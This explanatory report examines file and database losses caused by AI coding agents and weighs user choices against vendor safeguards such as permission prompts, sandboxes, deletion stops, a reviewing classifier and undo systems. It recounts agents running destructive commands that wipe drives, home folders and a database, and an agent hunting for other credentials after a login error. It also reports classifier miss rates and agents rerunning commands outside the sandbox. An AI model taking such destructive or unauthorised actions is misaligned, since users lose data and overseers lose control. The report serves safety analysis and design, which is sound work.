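In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex requested permission to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, edited the file with `sed`, and searched for the new word. The script would change one word in one file, but the user had to work that out from the code. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user is allowed to change.

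A short command may not show what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever instructions the file `setup.py` contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. Each project defines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another, and a user who sees only the command can't tell which it is.

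In several real cases, users might still have lost files even if they had read every prompt. One Claude Code user lost 48,218 files. A prompt naming the test copy would have looked correct even to a careful reader, because the name didn't reveal the links to the live files. When Claude Code destroyed part of the Mythic Society's archive, the only clue in the command was the wrong kind of quotation mark around a variable. An expert might have spotted it, but most users would not have.

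### Three real commands

The command that emptied Tassos's D: drive, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, is short and clearly shows its target. A Windows programmer who read it would almost certainly have refused. Tassos, who was not a programmer, would have recognised the name of the drive where he kept his files, but he might not have known what `rmdir` and `/s` would do to it. Most of Yan's participants had no technical background either, and they refused a deletion about two-thirds of the time, but they had read in plain language that the assistant was asking to delete something permanently.

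Antigravity might not have shown him that text. Zhong and colleagues blame a quotation-mark bug for cutting the path short. If that happened after a prompt would have appeared, Tassos would have seen the full path of a cache folder and had good reason to approve. So a prompt might have saved his files if it had shown only `d:\`, but probably not if it had shown the full path.

The command that deleted LovesWorkin's home folder, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, was harder to catch because only its last item was wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they looked more closely when a request was unexpected, but this user had asked for a cleanup, so a deletion command would not have seemed unusual.

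Some people do catch this mistake. In the Lemmy discussion, one programmer described an agent that had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When asked to delete it, the agent proposed `rm -rf ~`, which would have deleted the home folder, and the programmer refused. Zhong and colleagues list a similar case that began with a file named `~` and ended with the loss of the home folder. The programmer on Lemmy had an easier command to judge, however, because the tilde stood alone and was the subject of the request. A tilde is much easier to miss at the end of a list of correct names. A user who read every `rm -rf` command to the end would probably have refused LovesWorkin's, but Anthropic's results suggest that most people would have approved it.

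Mike Wolak reportedly had left the prompts on, the safeguard other users are blamed for switching off, but by Docker's account he approved the command that deleted his files. One case can't show how often prompts fail, and it's unclear why this one did because the exact command is unknown. If the prompt plainly showed that the deletion would start at the top of the disk, Wolak overlooked it, as most of Anthropic's testers overlooked the dangerous command in their test. If a variable or a script hid the target, closer reading might not have helped.

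## Whether users made an informed choice

A user who turned off the prompts is more to blame if they understood what that meant. They had to know that the agent would run commands without asking, that one command could destroy files far outside the project, and which protections would still work. Steipete, who used Claude Code's bypass flag on an everyday Mac and kept hourly backups, clearly knew the first two. Tassos, the photographer who lost his D: drive, may have known only the first.

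### How many people turn the prompts off

The best figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. In June, 25% of interactive sessions started in permission-bypass mode. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for a shell command.

A small group of heavy users could account for most of the bypass sessions, so the 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of users always work without prompts. If a tenth of users always chose bypass mode and each started three times as many sessions as other people, they would produce the whole 25%. The 62% figure combines people who skipped every check with people who silenced the prompt for one harmless command, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

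By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers nearly the same thing. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a line of Python can delete a folder just as `rm -rf` can.

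A user who writes a broad rule, such as one allowing Python, gets much less warning than one who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Users who don't know how the rules work may think they are only letting the agent run the project's own programs, and not realise that it can also delete files through Python without asking. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, so Anthropic evidently considers them a problem.

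The evidence for Antigravity is less direct. In 2026 a user listed 18 extensions that could answer its prompts automatically, with about 1.04 million downloads in total. The four most popular, including one called YoloMode, made up 86% of these. Downloads may overstate the number of users, since someone whose first extension failed may have tried several, and a few of the extensions also do other jobs. Still, anyone who installs a program to press the "Run" button clearly wants the prompts gone. These extensions can also make the evidence unclear after a loss, because the session's records may show an approval that the user never gave by hand.

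Anthropic's 25% and the 28% of damage reports that Zhong and colleagues attributed to automatic approval describe different work, so they are not directly comparable. If they described the same work, agents running without prompts would have caused damage at about 1.14 times the rate of other agents, and the prompts would hardly matter.

But Anthropic counted Claude Code sessions in June 2026, while Zhong and colleagues stopped collecting reports in March, and two-thirds of those reports concern other products. Their category also covers more than Claude Code's bypass mode.

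Sessions are also a poor measure of exposure. People may turn off the prompts mainly for long jobs, so a bypass session could contain many more commands than an ordinary one. If it contained three times as many, half of all commands would run in bypass mode, and the rate of damage per command in that mode would be 38% of the rate with prompts on.

The reported share of damage without prompts could just as easily be too low, because many reports leave out the setting. If 50% of the damage actually occurred with prompts off, bypass sessions would be three times as dangerous as the others. The two percentages therefore don't show whether turning off the prompts is safe or dangerous.

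### Why people do it

Answering prompts takes time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners for an October 2026 study of permission decisions. One said that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another said there were too many requests to go through, and that they had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly.

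Deadlines had the same effect. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing. Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, stopped reading the agent's output and only tested whether it ran.

Some users had a better reason to be less watchful. Three interviewees paid less attention because their agents worked inside a controlled environment such as a sandbox. In the researchers' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a request in such an environment, 57.0% when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% when safeguards limited risky actions. Rather than ignoring the danger, those respondents were relying on someone else's protection against it, which is reasonable if the protection works as its maker describes.

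People may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what the agent did, but in the interviews, where people had to explain themselves at length, almost half described partial understanding or none. One interviewee found the individual permission messages easy to follow but was no longer sure what the agent was doing after bypassing them. Another let the agent run and hoped for the best.

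The survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, suggests similar motives. They recruited people through LinkedIn, referrals and the research platform Prolific in August and September, and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Half of the respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. The most common reason for using an agent was to finish tasks faster (80%), and half hoped it would make development less mentally demanding, but answering dozens of prompts works against both aims.

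Wu and colleagues also asked how independently developers let agents work on 11 kinds of activity, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Many developers thus seem to apply a general level of trust to most of their work, whatever the stakes. The remaining 70% includes random error and adjustments that individual developers make for particular activities.

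Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers gave agents in each activity with their use of each safeguard, and found no significant link in any of the 110 comparisons. Steipete's combination of more freedom for the agent and more backups may therefore be unusual. One might expect more precautions from people who gave agents more freedom if they were knowingly accepting a greater risk. For most kinds of action, developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

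Of the developers asked, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But the known problems included passwords written into code, and a developer could know about those without knowing that a cache cleanup can erase a drive. The survey also took place in 2026, when many more cases were public than when Tassos installed Antigravity.

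When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, 34% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, and 19% mentioned ways to undo or contain mistakes. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could delete "without having to supervise every action".

In the Google developer forum thread *Is there an option or extension*, an Antigravity user, snrnsirh, asked for a way to confirm actions automatically for one test-running job while keeping the general settings strict. The available extensions either worked on whichever window was active or approved prompts in every conversation. A reply suggested the allowlist, which approves commands by name, not by conversation. Someone in this position may turn on a much broader setting than they want because it is the easiest to find.

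### What the names and warnings conveyed

The name of Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag includes both a warning and the check that the user gives up. Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` is more specific, but users can type `--yolo` instead. "YOLO", also Cursor's first name for its switch, suggests recklessness to people who know the slang, but doesn't indicate what they might lose. Cursor's later label, "Run Everything", accurately describes what happens, but it sounds dangerous only to someone who knows what a shell command can do.

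"Turbo" is the least informative of these names because it describes only a benefit. After Tassos's loss, one programmer pointed out that the mode doesn't make the model run any faster, though the agent can finish sooner because it doesn't wait for answers. Another suggested that "Risky" or "Danger" would be more accurate, but doubted that a Google product manager would agree.

Google's documentation for an early version of Antigravity used the label "Always Proceed" in two separate settings. In one, it meant that the agent would carry out its plans without waiting for the user to review them. The other setting was for terminal commands. According to Agentpedia's *Antigravity auto accept autopilot guide*, Google still treats plan review separately, and the newer permission presets don't change it. A user who remembers choosing "Always Proceed" may therefore have agreed only to skip the review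 of plans.

Anthropic asks for the most explicit consent. The first time a user starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If the user declines, the program closes. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and is only for isolated environments.

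Claude Code's warning dialog is strong evidence against a user who accepted it and then lost files on a personal laptop. But Claude Code saves the answer and doesn't ask again, so the user may have seen the warning months before the loss. The dialog doesn't appear in non-interactive runs. A company can also record the acceptance in the settings it manages, so its employees may never see the warning.

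Once bypass mode is available in a session, the user can enter it without typing "dangerously" again. Pressing Shift+Tab cycles through the modes and reaches bypass mode before auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass enabled, the menu for approving a plan also includes an option to switch to bypass mode with "no further prompts". The status bar shows the current mode, so an attentive user would notice the change.

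Cursor's documentation is much shorter. In its table of modes, Cursor recommends Run Everything when "You accept the risk and want zero prompts," but the table doesn't explain the risk. The data company Snowflake is clearer about the "Bypass Approvals" setting in its coding agent, CoCo: "The agent can still make destructive changes; you just won't be asked first." Snowflake describes the harm in one sentence, so the need to keep warnings short doesn't justify leaving it out.

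Early Antigravity users gave different accounts of the setup screen. One remembered Auto as the recommended option, with an assurance that Antigravity would make sure it didn't run dangerous commands. Others thought the screen explained the choices well, and one said it clearly stated that Turbo ran commands automatically. All of them could be right if the screen described Turbo accurately but overstated Auto's safeguards.

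That would matter in Tassos's case. He reportedly used Turbo, but one piece of evidence fits Auto at least as well. If he was using Auto, and that user remembered the assurance correctly, Tassos had relied on Google's promise to catch the kind of command that erased his drive.

### What happens when the user changes nothing

Even if the user had left the prompts on, the product often would not have requested approval, although people who blame the user for turning them off assume it would have. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six coding agents. The middle columns of the table cover the harness's own tools for reading and editing files, and the last column covers shell commands.

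| Product | Changing files in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can rerun a failed command outside it |
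| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |

Half of these products let the agent overwrite a project's files without asking, and in Cursor the agent could also overwrite files elsewhere on the disk. Whether a shell command needs approval depends on separate lists of rules. Because these rules match a command's wording and not its effect, a user who has never changed the settings can still lose files without seeing a prompt.

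The defaults have since changed to ask users for approval even less often. The table describes Claude Code in Manual mode, but in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later on every plan. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts this way. Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026. In both modes, a second AI model reviews many of the actions that users previously had to approve.

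Someone who installs either product today and keeps the default settings will therefore see few prompts. If the reviewing model lets a destructive command through, the vendor can't argue that the user switched the prompts off. It can still argue that it published the limits of the automatic review and that the user should have kept backups.

Many open-source products had no approval step in the first place, at least for one common type of action. Agents often reach outside services, such as databases and email, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what 41 popular open-source programs did by default when a model called an ordinary MCP tool. Of these, 25 were finished applications, including coding agents, and 16 were toolkits for building agents.

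The researchers had an AI coding agent trace each program's source code from the model's request to the action. A second agent, from another vendor, repeated this for 20 of the programs and reached the same result every time. The researchers also asked agents in several of the programs to delete a note from a test server. OpenCode and the four toolkits tested deleted it without asking, while Codex and another agent, Crush, showed a prompt when a user was present.

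By default, 32 of the 41 programs had no approval step: 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits. Of the other nine applications, seven asked before ordinary tool calls, Codex decided whether to ask based on labels that the tool's maker had attached, and Qwen Code used a second model to decide. The lack of a default approval step is less troubling in the toolkits, because the programmer who builds an agent with one can add an approval step, and 12 of the 16 provide a way to do so. The person who later uses that agent may not have that choice.

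Toolmakers often expect the application to ask the user for confirmation. Yao and colleagues describe a database server with a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool tries to get the user's confirmation through the application, but goes ahead if the application can't pass on the question. By default, Cline, a popular coding agent, neither passes on such questions nor asks before MCP calls. A user who connects Cline to this server could lose a database without having turned off any safeguard.

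These results don't cover shell commands, and a program that runs MCP tools without asking may still ask before running `rm`. The best-known commercial products also appear to require approval more often. Yao and colleagues paired each application with a sample of destructive tools and found that the application required no approval in 60.7% of the pairs. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro, the figure fell to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if all seven asked by default.

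### Protections that covered less than users thought

In its November 2026 documentation, Cursor describes its External-File Protection setting as preventing the agent from automatically "creating, modifying or deleting files outside the workspace". A cautious user could reasonably turn it on, enable auto-run and expect the rest of the disk to be safe.

Earlier that year, however, Cursor had acknowledged in the thread *Critical incident* that the protection didn't stop terminal commands. Macs had a sandbox as another layer of protection, but Cursor wrote that Windows had no equivalent, so any command the agent was allowed to run there could access everything the user could. The same settings therefore protected Mac and Windows users very differently, and the setting's name didn't indicate this.

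Cursor's reply also linked to three earlier complaints. In two, users said Cursor had deleted files across their whole system or drive. In the third, a user called its default auto-run allowlist "recklessly dangerous". So Cursor knew that users had misunderstood or disliked these limits. Cursor now says in its documentation that the separate File-Deletion Protection covers `rm` commands, so it may have closed part of the gap. The description of External-File Protection still doesn't mention the terminal.

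Commands on Cursor's allowlist skip the sandbox as well as the approval prompt, according to Cursor's documentation. A user can add a command by clicking "Add to allowlist" when Cursor asks about it. This removes the boundary that would have contained a mistake, though the click seems only to save future clicks. *Cursor Docs* (2026), from Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to software products, reports that Cursor revised its documentation in June 2026 to describe allowlists and the reviewing model as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. Users who set up an allowlist before then may have expected more protection from it than Cursor did.

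A Reddit user reported that Cursor's agent found a large existing application in the project and replaced it with a simple landing page. According to the news site PulseAugur's summary of the post, *Cursor AI agent deletes user project; known issue with no fix*, the agent was in its default auto-run mode, the protection against deletions was off by default, and Cursor's checkpoint system had failed to save a copy first. Cursor's support staff reportedly called this a "real product gap" that others had already reported.

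An AI model wrote the summary from that one post, so the quotation from Cursor's staff is third-hand, though the user did say in the post's title that support had called it a known issue. It is unclear whether the deletion protection would have helped, since the agent overwrote the files rather than just deleting them. But if the summary is right, the user had kept the default settings, and the one feature meant to make a mistake reversible didn't work.

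These gaps weaken the argument that a user accepted the risk. More than half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to approve requests when safeguards limited risky actions. If a safeguard doesn't cover the most dangerous kind of command, people who trust it will take risks they would otherwise have refused. The user who turned on both of Cursor's deletion protections still lost a Windows profile folder. That user had chosen more carefully than most, but had relied on the protections' misleading names.

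### Settings that did not do what the user chose

Antigravity had the opposite fault, since many users still got prompts after choosing "Always Proceed". In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode*, one user listed six failed attempts to stop them: turning on Turbo for terminal commands, choosing "Always Proceed" for reviews, installing an extension, writing rules for the agent, editing the settings file and marking every command as safe to run.

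A fault that produces extra prompts can leave users worse informed, even though it doesn't delete anything itself. A user who has changed several settings without effect has little reason to think carefully about the next one. The settings also stay selected, so if Google repaired the fault in an update, the prompts could disappear for people who had chosen "Always Proceed" months earlier and had since grown used to being asked. They might not remember having consented to this.

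Cursor users have reported a more serious fault. In August 2025, a user wrote in *Latest update reset settings around deletion, Cursor deleted files* that they had set auto-run to "Ask Every Time" when they installed the program, but found it set to "Use Allowlist" after an update. Their allowlist was empty, so they assumed the agent still couldn't delete anything by itself, but it deleted a file without asking. Cursor's "undo all" button didn't bring the file back, so the user had to restore it with git.

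The forum reply said the user could change the setting back to "Ask Every Time", but didn't confirm or deny that the update had changed it. The user presumed that the update was responsible, and the screenshot they posted could show only the current setting, not the earlier one. One report doesn't establish how often this happened.

Even if the user was wrong about the update, Cursor now tells new users that an empty allowlist works the same way as "Ask Every Time", but this user had an empty allowlist and the agent still deleted a file. Perhaps the agent used Cursor's own delete tool and the list covered only terminal commands. If the update did change the setting, the user's configuration would have shown auto-run switched on after the loss, even though the user had only ever chosen to be asked every time.

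## Whether safer designs were available

A vendor is more to blame for a loss if it hadn't built, or had left off, a practical safeguard that would have prevented the loss. But a feature that appeared in autumn 2026 doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless in 2025. Four designs could have prevented many of the reported losses: a fixed block on the worst deletions, a sandbox, a second AI model that reviews commands, and a way to undo the agent's actions.

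### A fixed stop on the worst deletions

The simplest design is a check that stays on in every mode. Before a command runs, the harness checks whether it would delete the root directory of a disk, the home folder or another location that hardly any programming task requires deleting. This check needs no information about the project or the user.

Claude Code has a check for dangerous deletions, which stays on in bypass mode unless the user sets a separate variable to turn it off. In May 2026 Anthropic described it in its documentation as "a circuit breaker against model error". By November it covered much more than `rm -rf /`, including drives mounted from outside the system and deletions inside a second shell. Anthropic's example is a `find` command with almost the same quotation-mark mistake as the one that destroyed part of the Mythic Society's archive in July 2026.

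The check is stricter for Windows commands. When the agent uses PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command shell, Claude Code refuses to delete a drive's top level, the folders directly below it or the user's home folder. It also refuses `cmd /c rd /s /q C:\Users`, where `rd` is another name for `rmdir`, so the rule covers commands like the one that emptied Tassos's D: drive. Claude Code blocks these commands without showing a prompt, so nobody can approve them by accident.

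The check rarely interrupts most users, since few tasks involve deleting a home folder. But it can falsely warn of a dangerous `rm` when Claude Code can't work out how the shell will read a command. Anthropic's documentation gives no error rate. It does list five environment variables that turn off all or part of the check, which suggests some users found it a nuisance. One is for people who work on an external drive and would otherwise get a prompt when the agent deletes an ordinary build folder.

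The check existed by April 2026. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026), an article for the security company Backslash, describes two fixes to it. On 20 April Anthropic fixed a fault that let some commands skip the check when the sandbox approved them automatically. On 28 May it fixed another that let `rm -rf $HOME/` through because the check compared paths as text and missed the version with a trailing slash. According to release notes reprinted by Matins (2026), Anthropic removed several other prompts from bypass mode on 1 May but kept this one.

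It is unclear whether the check existed in December 2025, when Claude Code deleted LovesWorkin's home folder. If it did, it failed to catch the command, which ended in `~/`, with the same final slash that later caused the check to miss `$HOME/`.

Cursor and Antigravity offer weaker protection in their most permissive modes. Cursor's File-Deletion Protection is optional, and Antigravity's deny rules help only if the user anticipated the dangerous command. It's unclear whether either product also has a built-in stop. If Antigravity had one in July 2026, it didn't prevent the loss of the C: drive.

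A fixed stop was practical well before 2026. Software can recognise `rmdir /s /q d:\` by comparing its target with a short list of paths, so Google could have included such a stop when it launched Antigravity in November 2025. Checking the command in its final form is harder, because the quotation-mark bug may have cut Tassos's path short only after any such check. Claude Code reduces this risk by treating some unfinished paths as the most destructive path they could become. For example, it treats `"C:\$name"` in a `cmd` deletion as the whole C: drive, in case `$name` is empty.

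### Sandboxes

Unlike a fixed stop, a sandbox doesn't have to recognise a bad command to block it. It blocks both `rm -rf ~/` and a Python script that tries to do the same thing, but it leaves the project itself exposed.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code for Linux and Mac on 20 October 2025, according to its release notes. The next day, Mike Wolak reported that he had lost his files. The sandbox could have contained that deletion, but users had to turn it on, and few could have heard of it by then. LovesWorkin had seven weeks to learn about it before their own loss. cmaven's *Claude Code’s 5 Permission Modes*, a personal blog post, blames both losses on running in "YOLO mode" without isolation. The post is probably right about the isolation, but Docker reports that Wolak was not using the bypass flag.

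Sandboxes often interfere with legitimate work. In 41 of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found a sandbox that was too strict, too loose to prevent harm, or both. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics processor. The harness then offers to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough offers some users turn the sandbox off. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

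Part of the problem is that the underlying tools can't give an agent access to more folders once its sandbox is running. Gemini CLI uses Docker and Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, and both set which folders the agent can see when the sandbox starts, so opening another folder means creating a new sandbox. Codex and Cursor use Landlock, a Linux feature that can tighten a running program's limits but can't loosen them.

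To measure the drawbacks of a sandbox, Zhong and colleagues also gave several agents 112 simple file tasks, such as moving or deleting one file. Codex, which has its sandbox on by default, completed them all and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without a sandbox. But Codex made 1.8 tool calls per task instead of about one, because commands often failed inside the sandbox and had to run again outside it.

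A second test was less encouraging. The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that tidied up code, secretly destroyed files. The sandbox stopped Codex's first attempt each time, but Codex then asked to run the command outside the sandbox, using an ordinary confirmation prompt that named the command but not the hidden damage. Users who want the sandbox's full protection have to forbid these reruns, which also prevents some legitimate commands from running at all.

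The biggest gap was on Windows. Cursor had no sandbox there at the time of *Critical incident*, and Claude Code's sandbox did not support Windows at launch. Many of the worst losses happened on Windows, including both Antigravity wipes and the 48,218 files that a Claude Code user lost in September 2026. A Windows user could have set up a virtual machine instead, which is reasonable to expect of a programmer but much less so of a photographer.

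On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a narrower form of containment. When the new setting is on, Claude Code's own editing tools cannot change files outside the project, whatever the mode. The setting doesn't cover shell commands, so it would not have stopped `rm` from deleting a home folder.

### A second model in the user's place

In auto mode, another AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews risky commands before they run instead of the user. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team customers on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

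Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up a project. It can mostly read files and edit them inside the project without going through the classifier, since version control can usually reverse a bad edit. Commands covered by a narrow allow rule, such as the command that runs the tests, mostly skip the classifier too. Most other shell commands go to the classifier, as do web requests and changes outside the project. By default, if the fixed stop recognises a deletion, Claude Code asks the user about it or refuses it instead of sending it to the classifier.

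The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The classifier receives what the user wrote, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. Before a command such as `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard`, Claude Code does tell the classifier whether the project contains uncommitted work.

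With this information, the classifier assesses what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) describes blocking destructive commands in auto mode as the main change in a June release. By November, the classifier's default rules blocked actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, as well as forced deletions whose target is a variable that was never set in the conversation.

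When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also approve a blocked action in conversation, but has to name the specific danger, such as the branch a command would overwrite, and some blocks stay in place even then.

Anthropic's engineers published error rates with the launch. On 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

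Much of that 17% resulted from the effort to reduce interruptions. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Roughly three in five of the final misses were therefore actions that the first stage had flagged and the second had cleared. The engineers found that in most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had authorised. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

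Later tests gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The attacks also covered data theft and other threats, so 7% is not the miss rate for accidental deletions. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

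The evidence from actual incidents is mixed. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and deleting resources that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the Mythic Society case, a classifier that may have been part of auto mode did not block the deletion but did block the agent's attempts to stop it.

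Auto mode became the default on some plans on 14 August 2026 and is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans. Organisations using Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law are an exception and still start in Manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Cursor, OpenAI and Google all had similar modes by the end of October.

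Before PocketOS lost its database, Anthropic had already seen an agent hit a login error and start searching files for other credentials. Its engineers took this example from the company's internal record of agent misbehaviour for their article launching auto mode. They wrote that Anthropic had already described such overeagerness in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS's agent was running on when it did much the same. Anthropic had built auto mode to defend against this kind of behaviour, but only in Claude Code, so it couldn't have helped a Cursor customer like PocketOS.

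### Holding changes until the user accepts them

The fourth design lets the agent make mistakes but keeps them reversible. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the disk. If the agent deletes a file, it disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk. New and edited files go into a separate store. At the end, the user sees a list of all the changes and either accepts or discards them, and the agent can't accept its own changes.

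YoloFS also saves a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive locations.

The researchers tested YoloFS on the 11 tasks with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these eight, a command meant to format code deleted two documentation files. Claude saw the deletions in the list of changes, went back to the snapshot and then read the script that had caused them.

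In the other three tasks, the agent saw the damage and accepted it. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude took this for a normal part of publishing the software. The original was still on the real disk, so the user could have rejected the change.

These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the people who built YoloFS also designed the tasks. A real session might change thousands of files, and the user might accept the list of changes as carelessly as others approve prompts. The experiment didn't test how well people review such lists. In the September loss, a list would have shown more than seven times the expected number of deletions, which would at least have given the user a second chance to notice the problem.

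YoloFS causes little disruption. On the 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, less than half as often as without it. Reading and writing files took about as long as usual, and accepting more than 100,000 changed files added 3.5 seconds.

Its main limitation is that it is a research system from 2026 that runs only on certain versions of Linux, so it couldn't have saved Tassos's drive or LovesWorkin's Mac. It also can't reverse a command sent to an online service, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

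Some file systems have kept earlier versions of files since the 1970s. ZFS and Btrfs can restore a whole folder to an earlier state, but only if the user stores the data in their disk format. Claude Code has had a `/rewind` command since 29 September 2025, but it undoes code changes, which is much more limited than restoring a lost home folder. Vendors could have built more on these ideas, but it is harder to blame them for lacking a complete undo system in 2025 than for lacking a check against deleting drive roots.

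### What existed when each loss happened

| Date | Safeguard | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Code adds `/rewind` | |
| 20 October 2025 | Claude Code adds a sandbox on Linux and Mac | |
| 21 October 2025 | | Wolak reports the loss of his files |
| 27 November 2025 | | Antigravity wipes Tassos's D: drive |
| 8 December 2025 | | LovesWorkin reports the loss of a home folder |
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code previews auto mode | |
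| By 20 April 2026 | Claude Code has a fixed stop | |
| 24 April 2026 | | PocketOS loses its database |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Code's fixed stop recognises `$HOME/` | |
| 29 May 2026 | Cursor recommends Auto-review as its default | |
| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode reaches all Claude Code users | |
| 19 July 2026 | | Claude Code destroys part of the Mythic Society's archive |
| 21 July 2026 | | Antigravity wipes a user's C: drive |
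| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default on some plans | |
| September 2026 | | A Claude Code user loses 48,218 files |

The next table shows whether each design would have prevented the loss if it had been running and had supported the user's system. The answers are based on the versions that vendors described in November 2026 and on a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project. They are estimates, since several of the exact commands are unknown.

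| Loss | Fixed stop | Sandbox | Second model | YoloFS-style undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolak's files | Only if it refused the command outright | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Tassos's D: drive | Yes, if it saw the final path | Yes | Yes, if it saw the final path | Yes |
| LovesWorkin's home folder | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| PocketOS's database | No | Only by blocking the web request | Possibly | No |
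| Mythic Society's archive | Yes | Yes, if it excluded the Windows drives | Apparently not | Yes |
| Antigravity user's C: drive | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 48,218 files | No | Only if the live files were outside the boundary | Probably not | Yes, if the user read the list |

Wolak reportedly approved the command that deleted his files, so a fixed stop that asked for approval again might not have saved them, but one that refused to run the command would have.

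The September loss is the hardest to prevent by inspecting commands, because the damage came through links inside a test copy. A list of forbidden paths or a model reviewing the command would probably have missed the danger. A sandbox could have prevented the loss because the operating system checks where a file really is, and an undo system, which records what happened, could have reversed it.

The case against Google is the strongest. A short list of forbidden paths would probably have saved the C: drive in July 2026, almost eight months after Tassos's loss showed the need for one. Anthropic offered a sandbox before LovesWorkin's loss but left it off by default, so its defence is weaker than if the sandbox had been on, but stronger than if it had offered none.

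### What administrators can forbid

In a company, someone other than the person running the agent may decide whether bypass mode is available. By May 2026 an administrator could disable it in Claude Code through settings that employees can't override. Anthropic provides a similar setting for auto mode. Since 30 October 2025 a company has also been able to stop the agent from rerunning commands outside the sandbox.

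These controls shift some responsibility to the employer. If a company could have disabled bypass mode on machines with access to live systems and chose not to, the employee who used it was working within the company's rules. The controls don't protect people like Tassos or LovesWorkin, who had no administrator.

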